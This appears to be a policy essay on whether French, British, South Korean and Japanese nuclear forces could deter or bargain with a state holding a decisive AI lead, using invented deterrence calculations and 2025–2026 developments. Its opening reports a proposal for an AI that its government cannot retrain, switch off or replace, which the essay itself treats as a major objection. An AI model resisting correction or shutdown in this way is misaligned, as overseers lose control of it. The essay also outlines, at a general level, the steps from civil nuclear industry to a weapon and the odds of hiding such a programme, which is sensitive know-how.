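Forethought itself raises the main objection. For the promise to bind, the United States must be unable to retrain the AI, switch it off or replace it with an obedient one. That would mean permanently handing political and military power to a machine. Foreign inspectors would also have to check much more than how the AI was trained, a task the essay compares to predicting who would win a civil war.

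The plan's two main kinds of leverage mostly belong to different countries. The Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan have the strongest positions in chips and chipmaking equipment, but none of them has nuclear weapons. Britain and France have nuclear weapons but much less control over the chip supply. The two groups would have to bargain together, and each country would have to trust the others not to settle separately with Washington.

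A threat to side with China would also be riskier for some countries than for others. Washington could respond to a British threat by delaying missile servicing, and Japan would be threatening to side with the country it most wants protection from.

### Which demands could a nuclear threat resist?

Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that nuclear weapons put an upper limit on coercion without ending it. A simple ratio from bargaining theory, sometimes called critical risk, helps to show where that limit lies. A government does better by standing firm than by giving way if the chance of nuclear war is below

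(what it loses by giving way) / (what it loses in a nuclear war).

The side with the higher ratio can tolerate more risk and should get its way. In the table, whose values are all invented, the small state loses 1,000 in a nuclear war. The ally also loses 1,000 without good defences, but only 200 with them.

| The ally's demand | Small state's loss if it gives way | Risk it will run | Ally's loss if it gives way | Risk the ally will run without defences | With defences |
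|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occupation of the whole country | 900 | 90% | 100 | 10% | 50% |
| An overseas territory | 100 | 10% | 50 | 5% | 25% |
| A one-sided trade treaty, backed by loss of AI access | 30 | 3% | 30 | 3% | 15% |
| A friendlier government, through covert interference | 50 | 5% | 50 | 5% | 25% |

On these numbers, nuclear weapons protect the country from occupation even if the ally has good defences, but they protect the overseas territory only while the ally has none. They give the small state no advantage in disputes over trade or interference, because it would be risking destruction for something that matters about as much to the ally as to itself. Different numbers would change which threats nuclear weapons could deter, but a nuclear threat would still be much more believable against an invasion than against a tariff.

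Two historical cases fit this pattern. Britain already had nuclear weapons in 1956, when it and France invaded Egypt to regain control of the Suez Canal. The United States refused to support the pound until Britain agreed to withdraw, which it did. In the 1960s Washington blocked the export of large computers that France wanted for its weapons programme, and France's existing bombs gave it no way to force the sale. France responded by funding its own computer industry.

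Another advantage of covert interference is that the victim may not be sure who is responsible. A government could hardly threaten nuclear war over forged videos or a hacked party headquarters while it was still arguing about who was behind them.

Loss of AI access is harder to classify because its effects build up. A month without the best models would do a country little harm. After ten years without them, the leading AI state might be able to find the country's submarines and stop its missiles, which would put its survival in doubt. But the loss on any single day would be too small to justify a nuclear threat. France's refusal to define its vital interests is meant to discourage gradual pressure, but an American president could still assume that France would not start a nuclear war over access to AI.

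The demand in Forethought's second stage is also a poor match for a nuclear threat because it would require the United States to give up control of its most powerful technology permanently, whereas deterrence only requires an opponent not to act. The United States would have so much at stake that it would run a high risk before agreeing. France's second-strike capability is more useful as an unstated deterrent to conquest. If the United States would lose several cities by conquering France, it would give up very little by promising never to do so, and it might make that promise in exchange for cooperation it values.

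### Hedging without making a threat

Deterring an ally means telling it that a particular act would bring nuclear retaliation. Hedging means keeping weapons that could reach the ally if relations broke down, without threatening it. De Gaulle was hedging when he asked who would govern in twenty years, and so was Macron in his sentence about powerful states.

An open threat against the United States would harm France or Britain even if they never carried it out. The United States could withdraw its guarantee, intelligence and warning data, all of which help them against Russia. They would then be better protected against an unlikely American attack but more exposed to a Russian one, which worries them more. A threat would also give an AI leader a reason to start trailing its ally's submarines.

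A hedge avoids most of these drawbacks and can quickly become a threat, because a president can change policy in one speech, while building an independent missile takes well over a decade. The hedge may be useful even in peacetime. In a Marine Corps University Press article on "nuclear opportunism", Park cites Mark Bell's argument that nuclear weapons embolden states to ignore their allies' wishes. De Gaulle felt free to take France out of NATO's military command in 1966 partly because of its new nuclear force.

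France can hedge more cheaply than Britain because it has already paid for most of what a hedge needs. It makes its own missiles and warheads, and Macron said that its national tritium programme would let it keep producing them with "total independence". France takes no part in NATO's nuclear mission, and Washington has had almost sixty years to get used to a French force with no named enemy. France can therefore add warheads or buy a better missile under its existing policy, without accusing anyone.

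Britain would first have to pay for a missile of its own to replace Trident. Britain also commits its submarines to NATO's defence, so a programme designed to work against American wishes would look like a break with the alliance. It could more easily justify keeping spare parts and a servicing site at home to guard against delays.

The French hedge has gaps too. France's naval nuclear aircraft fly from a carrier with American catapults, and the carrier's planned successor will also use them. The United States has exercised with French forces for decades and probably knows their habits better than Russia does. French weapons would still make an American attack on France extremely dangerous today. But if the United States gained a decisive AI advantage, the hedge would depend on French submarines staying hidden from a navy that has trained with them.

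## Could French and British nuclear weapons protect the rest of Europe?

France built its nuclear force to protect itself. Since 2025, doubts about the United States have led several of France's neighbours to ask whether France and Britain could protect them too. France has made a limited offer, which ten countries have accepted.

### Why it is harder to protect others

In 1961 de Gaulle asked President Kennedy whether he would sacrifice New York to save Paris. He got no reply, according to Hindustan Times' *France's Nuclear Forces Bring In Neighbors to Keep Russia in Check*, a reprinted Wall Street Journal report. Europeans now ask France the same question, which RAND's *Can France Overcome Its Own Nuclear Doctrine?* (2025) frames as whether France would trade Paris for Helsinki.

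The critical-risk ratio implies that France should accept a far smaller risk of nuclear war to protect an ally such as Finland than it would to save itself. If Russia's conquest of Finland were a tenth as bad for France as a nuclear war, France should accept no more than a 10 per cent risk of such a war to prevent it.

A protector will run a higher risk if it cares more about the ally or expects to lose less in a war. France relies on caring more. Xavier Chatel, Macron's adviser on strategic affairs, argues that France, unlike the United States, shares a continent and an economy with its neighbours. The United States can rely partly on losing less, because it has enough accurate weapons to destroy some of Russia's before they are launched.

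France's arsenal is too small to protect the rest of Europe. The Atlantic Council, an American think tank, counts roughly 300 French warheads against 1,718 deployed Russian ones, plus about 1,500 shorter-range Russian weapons meant for battlefields. If Russia used one of these battlefield weapons against troops in Poland, the United States could answer with a single bomb. French doctrine rejects step-by-step nuclear war. It allows one warning strike, never repeated, and then a strategic attack that would probably bring Russian warheads down on French cities. France's threat to go that far is more believable if France itself is attacked than if it is defending another country.

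### From a debate to a Rafale in Germany

In March 2025, Macron opened what he called a strategic debate on protecting Europe with French nuclear weapons. He soon attached conditions, which RAND quotes: France would not pay for other countries' security, the arrangement must not reduce France's own security, and only the French president would decide whether to use the weapons.

Britain first tied itself more closely to Washington by announcing in June 2025 that it would buy 12 F-35A aircraft to carry American nuclear bombs under NATO's nuclear sharing. Because the bombs are American, they cannot protect an ally that Washington has decided not to defend.

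A month later Britain and France signed the UK Government's *Northwood Declaration* (2025). They agreed that their nuclear forces are independent but "can be coordinated", and that both countries would respond to any extreme threat to Europe. They did not say the response would be nuclear. IISS's *The Northwood Declaration* (2025) points out that Britain had never publicly considered such coordination with anyone but the United States, and that France had never publicly said it could coordinate its forces with anyone.

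Cooperation has since extended to air exercises. In December 2025 British officials became the first foreigners to watch Poker, France's regular rehearsal of a nuclear air strike. RAF Typhoon fighters then joined French Rafales in another nuclear exercise, Rummy, which the Ministry of Defence's *UK-France deepen nuclear defence ties in first joint exercise* (2026) announced in October. In November the two governments agreed to use each other's trials facilities, according to the Cabinet Office's *UK-France Nuclear Steering Group Advances Progress Under Northwood Declaration* (2026). China Military Online's *First-ever UK-France joint nuclear exercise reflects Europe's security anxiety* (2026) presents Rummy as the move from paper commitments to practical operations.

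The largest change came at the Île Longue submarine base on 2 March 2026, in the speech published as *Déclaration de M. Emmanuel Macron, président de la République, sur la dissuasion*. Macron announced that France would

- add warheads to its arsenal;
- stop publishing the total;
- let nuclear-armed aircraft deploy for a time to allied countries;
- bring allies into its nuclear exercises, with conventional forces of their own.

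He called the policy *dissuasion avancée*, or forward deterrence. Under it, France will not share the decision to fire, the planning or the definition of its vital interests, and there will be "no guarantee in the strict sense". He argued that a rigid promise would lower the threshold for nuclear use and make France easier to predict.

Eight countries had joined by the time of the speech: Britain, Germany, Poland, the Netherlands, Belgium, Greece, Sweden and Denmark. Norway followed by June. Defence24's *France embraces adaptive deterrence. Poland joins forward nuclear deterrence programme* dates Finland's decision to 14 September. On 2 December the Netherlands signed a framework agreement with France, as the Russian state outlet Sputnik reported in *France, Netherlands Announce Stronger Cooperation on Nuclear Deterrence* (2026).

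Germany has gone furthest. It set up a nuclear steering group with France in March, and in July a nuclear-capable Rafale visited the Nörvenich air base near Cologne, though nobody has said that it carried a nuclear weapon. *Backed by France, Macron sees Germany as nuclear-deterrence 'vanguard' in Europe* (Höller, 2026) reports that German conventional forces would also join a French nuclear exercise. Germany has a looser arrangement with Britain under the Kensington Treaty of July 2025, which commits both countries to a defence dialogue that includes nuclear issues.

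The French offer differs from NATO's nuclear sharing in ways that matter to the hosts.

| | NATO nuclear sharing | French forward deterrence |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons on allied soil | American bombs, kept there permanently | French missiles, for short deployments |
| Who would deliver them | Mostly the host's own pilots | French crews only |
| Who decides | The American president, with the host's consent | The French president |
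| What allies contribute | Aircraft, bases, a share in NATO's planning | Airfields, escorts, tankers, warning data |

### What Germany, Poland and the Nordic states want

German Chancellor Friedrich Merz presents the French offer as a supplement to NATO's arrangements. Germany has few alternatives because it renounced nuclear weapons in the 1990 treaty that allowed it to reunify. The Polish government-funded institute OSW (2026) notes that France and Germany have both tried to keep expectations low since their nuclear dialogue began in August 2025.

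France and Germany's hardest disagreement may concern conventional missiles. Germany is acquiring several types with ranges from 500 km to more than 2,000 km, and Moscow is about 1,600 km from Berlin. Al-Ahed News' *France Seeks Clarity on German Missile Strategy Amid Nuclear Concerns*, a summary of a Financial Times report, says French officials fear that Moscow would hold France responsible for a German strike on Russia. If France promises to protect Germany, a German decision could draw it into a nuclear crisis, a risk that any protector runs.

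Poland wants more than France is offering. CSIS's *France's Nuclear Offer to Europe* reports that Poland earlier wanted NATO's nuclear mission, which uses American bombs, extended eastward. Prime Minister Donald Tusk still welcomed the Île Longue speech. According to Lawfare, Poland has also signalled that it may eventually need its own nuclear programme, and people in Sweden, Norway and the Netherlands have publicly debated national or multinational weapons. All four countries have signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which forbids them to build nuclear weapons.

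The Nordic governments have been careful. Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, told the Wall Street Journal that his country has no plans for nuclear weapons on its soil in peacetime. He thinks the project will take 10 to 15 years. Norway's foreign minister, Espen Barth Eide, said it "doesn't replace anything". The three Baltic states, the most exposed to Russia, are not among the ten, and Italy declined to join.

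Macron said forward deterrence would reduce the temptation for states to build their own nuclear weapons. The Atlantic Council warns that the states nearest Russia might still be tempted if they decide the protection is too weak. For now the offer probably delays such programmes, because a government that has just joined would find it hard to say publicly that it does not trust the arrangement.

### Would the promise hold against Russia?

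Many critics object that France alone would decide whether to use its weapons. One minister from a partner country joked to the Wall Street Journal that the French would let Europeans take part in deterrence "as much as the Americans". But War on the Rocks points out that an American president also has the final word, despite NATO's consultation procedures, so sole control is a weak reason to prefer the American guarantee. A better reason is that allies would lose practical experience. *Macron's Nuclear Gamble* (2026) argues that allies learn a good deal by training their own pilots for nuclear missions, which the French scheme does not let them do. France also deals with each partner separately, so defence officials call one another to compare what Paris has told them.

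The French presidential election in the spring of 2027 is a more serious problem. Marine Le Pen's National Rally leads the polls, and its position on a European role for the deterrent is unclear. The Atlantic Council describes Jordan Bardella, another possible candidate from the party, as an outspoken opponent of such a role. The Wall Street Journal says the party has implicitly endorsed forward deterrence, because France keeps full control. Bruno Tertrais expects France to lose credibility with its allies and Russia if a National Rally candidate becomes president. A new president could cancel exercises and deployments in a day. The extra warheads and new radars would remain, but they would then protect only France.

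Macron did not say what the larger arsenal would cost, but he said he wanted partners to help with early warning, air and missile defence, and long-range conventional missiles. Fissile material, as well as money, limits how far the arsenal can grow, because France stopped making it for weapons in 1996. France has enough in reserve to add some warheads but, in the Atlantic Council's judgement, not enough for a large expansion.

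Few specialists think France and Britain could take over from the United States. The Center for Security Studies' *Europe's Changing Nuclear Landscape* (2026) finds that forward deterrence offers no concrete alternative if the American guarantee collapses. Vipin Narang, who oversaw nuclear policy at the Pentagon under President Biden, called forward deterrence probably better than nothing. The Bulwark's *America's Nuclear Umbrella Is Open and Must Stay Open* says Britain built its force mainly to answer an attack on Britain, and always assumed larger American forces would support its promises to others.

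These critics may be setting too high a standard, because Russia can be deterred without being sure that France would fight for Warsaw. If losing its main cities would be ten times as bad for Russia as taking Poland would be good, a chance of retaliation above one in ten is enough. Nicole Grajewski of Sciences Po, a university in Paris, says it is unclear whether the Russians believe the French would take that risk, but that they are "definitely paying attention". French missiles can reach Russian cities, and she regards the American bombs in Europe as mostly a form of political assurance. A French promise that most people doubt could therefore still deter Russia from a full invasion. It would be less likely to deter a small land grab, because nobody would expect a nuclear war over one.

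### When the protector's own retaliation is in doubt

French, British and German officials designed these arrangements with Russia in mind, and the critics above also write about Russia. Applying their arguments to a state with a decisive AI advantage is therefore an inference. Macron came closest to discussing such a state when he cited the improving defences of France's competitors as one reason for adding warheads.

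A guarantee depends on two chances. One is the chance that France would fire for an ally, q, and the other is the chance that its weapons would survive and get through, s. If an attacker gains V by taking the ally and loses D when the weapons land, it expects to lose more than it gains when

q × s × D > V.

The figures in the table are illustrative. V is 100 and D is 1,000. The attacker sees a 90 per cent chance that France would fire to save itself and a 20 per cent chance that it would fire to save an ally.

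| Chance that French weapons get through | Expected loss from attacking France | Expected loss from attacking an ally |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 855 | 190 |
| 50% | 450 | 100 |
| 14% | 126 | 28 |
| 10% | 90 | 20 |

The top row is a plausible guess for Russia today, and in that case both France and its ally are safe. The 14 per cent row describes an AI leader with a 75 per cent chance of sinking the French submarine and a defence that stops 99 per cent of warheads. France could barely deter an attack on itself, and its promise to Poland would not deter an attack there. On these numbers, the guarantee fails once s drops below one half, while France's own deterrent lasts until s is about one in nine. An AI leader could therefore defeat France's guarantee to its allies long before it could defeat France's own deterrent.

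The table overstates the defender's ability to deter an attack, because one or two warheads getting through would do far less damage than 80. It also holds q constant, although a French president who expected the missiles to fail would be less willing to fire them to defend another country, since France would still face retaliation.

Exercises, visits and steering groups mostly raise q. If they doubled q to 40 per cent, the guarantee would hold until s fell to 25 per cent. This increase might be enough while an AI lead is modest, but it cannot help much once submarines are easy to find.

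Coordination between Britain and France under the Northwood Declaration could raise the chance that at least one missile submarine survives to fire. If the state leading in AI faced both a British and a French submarine, hunted each independently and believed that both would fire, the chance of at least one warhead landing would rise from 14 per cent to about 21 per cent. The submarines belong to different classes, so one detection method is less likely to work on both. But Britain and France would have to be equally ready to fight for the ally under attack, and neither has promised to.

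France would gain more from maintenance that lets it send a second submarine to sea than from building more warheads to load onto the first. Against a defence that intercepts each warhead with 99 per cent probability, a submarine carrying the usual 80 warheads has a 55 per cent chance of getting at least one through. Raising its load to 96 would increase that chance to 62 per cent. Sending a second submarine, also with 80 warheads, would increase it to 80 per cent and give the attacker another submarine to find.

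The value of the French promise depends largely on which country leads in AI. If the United States leads and remains a loyal protector, the promise is only a backup to the American guarantee. It would offer little protection if the United States turned on an ally. President Trump has repeatedly said that he wants Greenland, which belongs to Denmark, one of the ten partners, and hardly anyone would expect France to risk nuclear war with the United States over it.

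If China leads in AI, it may not want to attack Europe itself, but it could help Russia by passing on the position of a French submarine or selling missile-defence software. Russia could then use some of China's AI advantages to threaten Poland. Macron spoke of possible coordination between adversaries and of Russia's "extreme dependence" on China.

### Are scattered aircraft harder to destroy?

Macron said France's nuclear-capable aircraft could spread across the continent like an "archipelago", just as its missile submarines disappear into the ocean, and that this would complicate an enemy's calculations. Aircraft are harder to hide than submarines, though, because airfields don't move and satellites can watch them.

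Spreading aircraft across more airfields helps against an attacker short of good missiles. Suppose each missile independently has a 90 per cent chance of destroying the aircraft at its target airfield. With one missile per airfield, the attacker would destroy all the aircraft about 66 per cent of the time if they were spread across four airfields, but only 12 per cent of the time if they were spread across twenty. Firing two missiles at each of the twenty would raise that to 82 per cent. An AI leader, or Russia, could easily spare the forty missiles required.

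France would do better to hide which airfields hold its nuclear weapons. If the weapons might be at any of a hundred airfields, the attacker would need 200 missiles and would have to strike most of Europe. An AI lead could help the attacker narrow the search, because nuclear weapons need guards, special vehicles, secure storage and tanker aircraft. Software that compared satellite images with radio traffic might identify the airfields that really had the weapons. France could respond with decoy convoys and deployments without nuclear weapons, which cost much less than submarines.

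Geography helps less than Macron implied, because most of the partners lie east of France and their airfields would have less warning of a Russian attack. A missile fired from Kaliningrad, the Russian territory between Poland and Lithuania, could reach a Polish base in a few minutes, and aircraft on alert might need three minutes to take off. Aircraft would be safer in western Germany but would have farther to fly. JEWEL, a European programme for detecting missiles from space, could add a few minutes of warning everywhere and reduce dependence on American satellites.

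Every host also needs secure communications with Paris. Stokes (2026), in *The Archipelago and the Umbrella*, worries about confused signals between France and NATO and about friction over bases. France has a further reason to be careful when facing an AI leader, because each new link is another network that an intruder could enter.

The aircraft are still useful, because their cruise missiles force the AI leader to pay for a second kind of defence. They are also the natural weapon for France's single warning strike. That use is risky, though, because if the AI leader shot the strike down, it would learn that its defences worked just when France most needed it to doubt them.

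Dispersal's strongest protection is political. An attacker would have to bomb Germany and Poland to destroy French weapons there, and American troops are stationed in both countries. That should deter Russia or China as long as Washington cares what happens to those troops, but it would not deter the United States. Any AI leader might also find it easier to frighten the host governments than to bomb their countries, because French aircraft can land only where a government lets them, and some governments would prefer not to host them in a crisis.

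## Would South Korea and Japan seek nuclear weapons or move closer to Washington?

South Korea and Japan have no neighbour that could offer them what France is offering Germany and Poland. Both rely on an American guarantee, and both are close to nuclear-armed North Korea, China and Russia. Either could build its own nuclear weapons. The debate in both countries is about North Korea, China and doubts about Washington, and no official quoted in press coverage of it gives AI as a reason to build a bomb. Another state's AI lead would still affect how useful a bomb would be to them and how dangerous it would be to build one.

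### From reactor fuel to a warhead

Nuclear latency is the ability to build nuclear weapons quickly without having done so. A government that preserves it on purpose is hedging, much as France hedges with weapons it already has. Getting from a civil nuclear industry to a usable weapon takes five steps:

1. Obtain highly enriched uranium or plutonium. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civil nuclear plants, counts 25 kg of uranium-235 or 8 kg of plutonium as roughly enough for one weapon.
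2. Convert the material to metal and machine it into a core.
3. Build the explosives that squeeze the core, and test them with a harmless metal in its place.
4. Make the device small and tough enough for a missile.
5. Build several, and keep them where an enemy cannot destroy them all.

A civil nuclear industry helps most with the first step, obtaining fissile material. Power stations typically burn uranium enriched to 3 to 5 per cent, while a weapon needs about 90 per cent. Reaching 4.5 per cent takes about three-quarters of the work needed to reach 90 per cent. Plutonium forms inside reactor fuel as it burns, and a reprocessing plant separates it chemically from the used fuel.

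| | South Korea | Japan |
|---|---|---|
| Enrichment | No plant | A commercial plant at Rokkasho, in the north |
| Reprocessing | No plant | A large plant at Rokkasho, decades late |
| Separated plutonium | None | About 44 tonnes, of which less than 9 are in Japan |
| Missiles | Ballistic missiles on land and on submarines | Cruise missiles; no ballistic missiles, but solid-fuel space rockets |
| Submarines | Diesel-electric; a nuclear-powered one planned for the late 2030s | Diesel-electric; nuclear power under discussion |
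| Legal limits | Non-Proliferation Treaty; nuclear agreement with Washington | The same, plus a law that restricts nuclear energy to peaceful uses |
| Shortest public estimate | Six months | "Virtually overnight" |
| Longer estimate | About a year | Three to five years |

Japan is much further along than South Korea on nuclear materials, with enough plutonium at home for about 1,000 weapons by the IAEA's measure. South Korea is ahead on missiles.

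Estimates of how quickly South Korea or Japan could build nuclear weapons come from people with very different purposes. Suh Kune-yull, a nuclear engineer in Seoul, said in 2017 that South Korea could build them in six months if it put its resources together. Yoon Suk Yeol, then South Korea's president, said in 2023 that it could do so within a year. Joe Biden, then American vice-president, said in 2016 that Japan could do so "virtually overnight" when describing a warning he had given to China's leader. These claims assume a crash programme that nobody tries to stop.

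The three-to-five-year figure is the only one with a published cost estimate. It comes from an internal Japanese government study that the Sankei newspaper reported in 2006. The study estimated that a prototype small warhead would cost 200 to 300 billion yen. It assumed that Japan would build a new reactor and reprocessing line to make better plutonium, because plutonium from power stations gives off more heat and radiation and is harder to use in a weapon. A government in a hurry might accept power-station plutonium and finish sooner.

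South Korea would first have to build a reprocessing plant. According to a 1977 study at Oak Ridge, an American nuclear laboratory, a country could build a crude one in four to six months. That would take up nearly all of Suh's six months, so a year or two is more plausible. None of these estimates covers the fifth step, building a force that could survive an attack, which would take far longer, as the British and French programmes showed.

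### What South Koreans tell pollsters

Gallup Korea interviewed 1,001 adults by telephone in late August 2026. Sixty-five per cent thought South Korea should have its own nuclear weapons and 30 per cent did not, according to The Korea Times' *65% of S. Koreans support nuclear armament* (2026). Support was 78 per cent among voters of the conservative opposition and 60 per cent among those of the ruling Democratic Party.

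The East Asia Institute, a research body in Seoul, got a slightly higher figure from 1,547 adults in July, with 69.1 per cent in favour and 19.6 per cent against. It asked a narrower question, whether people would support nuclear weapons "if the North Korean nuclear threat persists". Korea JoongAng Daily's *South Korean support for nuclear armament nears 70% amid North Korean threat* (2026) gives the institute's results since 2022:

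| Year | Support |
|---|---|
| 2022 | 69.6% |
| 2023 | 58.5% |
| 2024 | 71.4% |
| 2025 | 67.5% |
| 2026 | 69.1% |

The rise since 2025 is within the usual sampling error, but the drop in 2023 is larger than that. It followed the Washington Declaration of April 2023, in which Biden and Yoon created a Nuclear Consultative Group to discuss how the alliance would plan for nuclear war. Biden also promised a visit by an American missile submarine, and Yoon reaffirmed that South Korea would stay within the Non-Proliferation Treaty. American reassurance can therefore change opinion, but support for a South Korean bomb had recovered a year later, as North Korea and Russia drew closer.

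Fear of invasion explains only part of the support. In the Gallup poll, 55 per cent did not expect North Korea to start a war, and 58 per cent of that group still wanted nuclear weapons. As reported, neither poll included a question about accepting sanctions or losing American protection in exchange for a bomb, so the figures provide little evidence of what South Koreans would give up to have one. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Poll finds 65 percent of South Koreans support nuclear armament* reports that Gallup's response rate was only 9.5 per cent.

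*Japan, South Korea not for nuclear weapons* (Dang, 2026) reports an American survey which found that support for nuclear weapons in Japan or South Korea could rise rapidly if the other country acquired them first.

### The submarine and enrichment agreement

In November 2025 President Trump and South Korean President Lee Jae Myung published a joint fact sheet on trade and security. The United States approved South Korea's plan to build nuclear-powered attack submarines and promised to work with Seoul to find fuel for them. The Korea Herald's *S. Korea, US to launch nuclear sub working groups* (2026) specifies that the submarines will carry conventional weapons. Washington also backed a process that would "lead to" civil uranium enrichment and reprocessing in South Korea.

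South Korea agreed to buy $25 billion of American military equipment and provide $33 billion in support for American troops in the country, according to Vanguard's *South Korea says to 'move forward' on nuclear subs with US* (2025). It also promised $350 billion in investment and shipbuilding, though this was also in return for lower tariffs. China's ambassador in Seoul warned that the nuclear submarine deal with Washington touched on global efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons.

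Seoul treats enrichment and reprocessing separately from its plan for nuclear-powered submarines. The Standard's *US, South Korea discuss nuclear cooperation in security talks* quotes a foreign ministry spokesman who called enrichment and reprocessing "purely for civilian and commercial purposes" and said submarines would need a separate agreement because they are a military use. South Korea plans to fuel the submarines with low-enriched uranium, which can't be used in a bomb without further enrichment.

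Progress in 2026 was slow. The first formal talks took place in Seoul in June. In September South Korea told the IAEA that it wanted to discuss an arrangement under Article 14 of its safeguards agreement, which lets a state take material out of normal inspection for military uses other than explosives. The Korea Times' *Time to turn ROK-US agreement into action* (2026) reports that at the end of October a presidential official said the follow-up talks were on hold and the two sides had set no date for a second round.

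South Korea's arms procurement agency still approved a plan on 6 November to start the nuclear submarine programme in 2027, launch the first submarine in the mid-2030s and deploy it later that decade. In *Korea's nuclear submarine project faces hurdles despite key approval*, Bahk (2026) points out that Seoul has no fuel agreement yet and that the plan covers only the first submarine. Democrats had just won both chambers of the US Congress, and a former South Korean vice defence minister expected many of them to oppose nuclear proliferation.

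The submarines would add to South Korea's nuclear latency in a limited way. Engineers would learn to build naval reactors, and the navy would gain a boat that can stay under water for months, as a hidden nuclear force must. But if the fuel comes from the United States, Washington can stop supplying it. An enrichment plant of its own would matter more to South Korea, because it would supply the material for the first step. Lee (2026), in *Long road ahead for Korea-US nuclear sub cooperation, says ex-US official*, reports a warning from Eliot Kang, a former American official, that talk of nuclear arms could complicate the submarine negotiations. If he is right, popular support for a bomb makes it harder for Seoul to get technology that would help it build one.

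### Japan's third principle

Japan's prime minister told parliament in 1967 that the country would not possess nuclear weapons, make them or allow them into its territory. Profile's *Кабмин Японии рассматривает возможность разрешить США ввозить ядерное оружие в страну* explains that these three non-nuclear principles do not have the force of law because they rest on a government decision and a parliamentary resolution. The first two are still binding because Japan is a member of the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

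The current argument is about the third of Japan's non-nuclear principles, which bars the introduction of nuclear weapons into the country. Washington has long read it as a ban on stationing weapons in Japan, not on visits by ships that carry them, and Japanese governments quietly accepted this reading during the Cold War. In 2010 the foreign minister, Katsuya Okada, told parliament that if Japan could not be safe without such a visit, the government of the day would have to decide and explain itself to the public. Later governments have kept that position.

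Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, wrote in a 2024 book that the country's ban on letting in nuclear weapons was unrealistic. Her coalition partner, the Japan Innovation Party, wants to consider nuclear sharing, though a foreign ministry official thought the risks outweighed the benefits. These details come from a Sankei report relayed by 洪 (2026) in *日本考慮增加緊急例外條款 允許美國核動力艦艇停靠港口加強核威懾*.

Japan is due to revise its three main security documents by the end of 2026. The government is leaning towards keeping the non-nuclear principles and writing Okada's exception for emergencies into the documents, according to *Japan Mulls Allowing Nuclear Weapons Entry in Emergencies* (2026), a Jiji Press report. It may also drop a reference to the principles from its arms export rules. UA.News' *Japan considers changing non-nuclear reference in arms transfer rules* reports that this possibility has worried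 some in the ruling coalition.

The exception would have little immediate effect because the US Navy took nuclear weapons off its surface ships and attack submarines in the early 1990s, and its new nuclear cruise missile for submarines is not due until the 2030s. Nobukatsu Kanehara, a former senior official, still argues in *Japan port call by a nuclear-armed ship would help deter China* (The Japan Times, 2026) for changing the rule.

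Japan is also considering nuclear-powered submarines. *Japan Seen Pledging to Reach Conclusion on Nuclear Submarines* (2026) reported on 28 November that the revised documents would probably commit Japan to studying the question and reaching a conclusion. Building the submarines would cost trillions of yen. UA.News' *Japan coalition begins talks on nuclear submarines* adds that the government currently interprets the Atomic Energy Basic Act as forbidding non-civilian use of nuclear plants, so it would have to address that restriction first.

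None of these steps would give Japan its own nuclear weapons. The port-call exception would tie it more closely to American nuclear weapons, and the submarines would be conventionally armed.

### The case for hurrying

If a government in Seoul or Tokyo came to believe that one state would have a decisive AI advantage by the mid-2030s, it might conclude that it had to build nuclear weapons before then or lose the chance. Once the leading state could watch every industrial site and strike any of them with little risk, no country without nuclear weapons could build them. A country that already had them might at least make the leading state hesitate.

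A small arsenal may also look easier to build than frontier AI. Forethought, whose plan for middle powers is meant for Japan, South Korea, Britain and the rest of Europe, advises them against developing frontier AI because they would find it very hard to catch up. It also warns that middle powers lose leverage the longer they wait, since the United States will keep pulling ahead. Britain and France already have the second-strike capability that the plan calls for, but South Korea and Japan would have to build one from nothing. Forethought does not discuss how they would do so, or whether they would be attacked before they finished.

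### The case against

A new arsenal is most vulnerable in its first years. Assume South Korea started in 2027, had a first weapon in 2029 and kept its first ten warheads at two sites. An attacker with a 95 per cent chance of destroying each site would have about a 90 per cent chance of destroying all ten. South Korea could try to put warheads on its diesel-electric submarines, which already carry ballistic missiles, but it would need a small, reliable warhead, and these boats must come up regularly to recharge. Its first nuclear-powered submarine is not due until the late 2030s, and a single boat cannot stay on patrol all year. The hidden part of the force would therefore arrive after the AI lead it was meant to counter.

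Japan and South Korea would struggle to hide a weapons programme even without better AI. Japan's separated plutonium is under inspection by the IAEA, which aims to detect any diversion within about a month. South Korea would have to build a reprocessing plant, which would give off heat and traces of radioactive gas. As in the earlier calculation for a hidden cyber intrusion, the risk of discovery builds up each month. At 5 per cent a month, a three-year programme would have a 16 per cent chance of staying secret. If AI raised the monthly risk to 15 per cent by comparing satellite images, purchases and the movements of engineers, that chance would fall to 0.3 per cent, and even a one-year programme would have only a 14 per cent chance. These monthly rates are invented, but they show how much harder better surveillance would make it to hide a slow programme.

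A government could leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty openly, but it would have to give three months' notice, so all its rivals would know how long they had to act.

### Who would attack, and who would object?

*Nuclear Politics* (2017), by Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro, offers a way to test both arguments. It argues that a state builds nuclear weapons only if it has both the willingness and the opportunity. A state is willing when it faces a serious threat and can't rely on an ally to meet it. It has the opportunity when its own forces, or an ally's protection, make a preventive attack too costly for its enemies. Few states meet both conditions, because well-protected states don't need the bomb and weak, unprotected ones get attacked before they have it. Israel's 1981 bombing of Iraq's reactor fits the latter pattern.

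Debs and Monteiro compare the cost of a preventive war with the shift in power that it would prevent. Adding the chance of success, p, gives a simple rule. A rival gains by attacking when

p × E > C,

where E is the harm the finished arsenal would do to the rival's position and C is the cost of the war. The table applies this to China with invented values.

| Situation | p | E | C | Gain from attacking |
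|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI lead, and the United States protects the new nuclear state | 50% | 100 | 80 | −30 |
| China leads in AI, and the United States still protects | 90% | 100 | 80 | +10 |
| China leads in AI, and the United States stands aside | 90% | 100 | 20 | +70 |
| China could easily defeat the finished arsenal | 90% | 10 | 20 | −11 |

If China leads, Seoul and Tokyo would be more willing to build their own weapons because the United States had fallen behind, but they would have less opportunity because the US protection they needed while building them would also be weaker. In the last row, China would have no reason to attack because the weapons would no longer worry it, but for the same reason they would not be worth building.

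The most dangerous time for a South Korean or Japanese nuclear programme is the middle of the AI race, when China can see that an arsenal would still matter and that it has a good chance of stopping one. The best argument for hurrying is that either country could start before then, but this works only if the United States agrees to shield the programme for years. South Korea would also have to worry about North Korea, which already has nuclear weapons and could fire on Seoul without any AI.

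If the United States leads in AI, it is very unlikely to attack an ally's laboratories, and the obstacle to an allied nuclear weapons programme is pressure from Washington. Debs and Monteiro describe how a protector can discourage an ally with threats of abandonment or with stronger commitments. Washington has used both with South Korea. President Park Chung-hee began a weapons programme in the early 1970s, when the United States was withdrawing troops. American officials made clear that the alliance was at stake, and in 1976 South Korea cancelled its purchase of a French reprocessing plant. The Washington Declaration is an example of discouraging an ally through stronger commitments.

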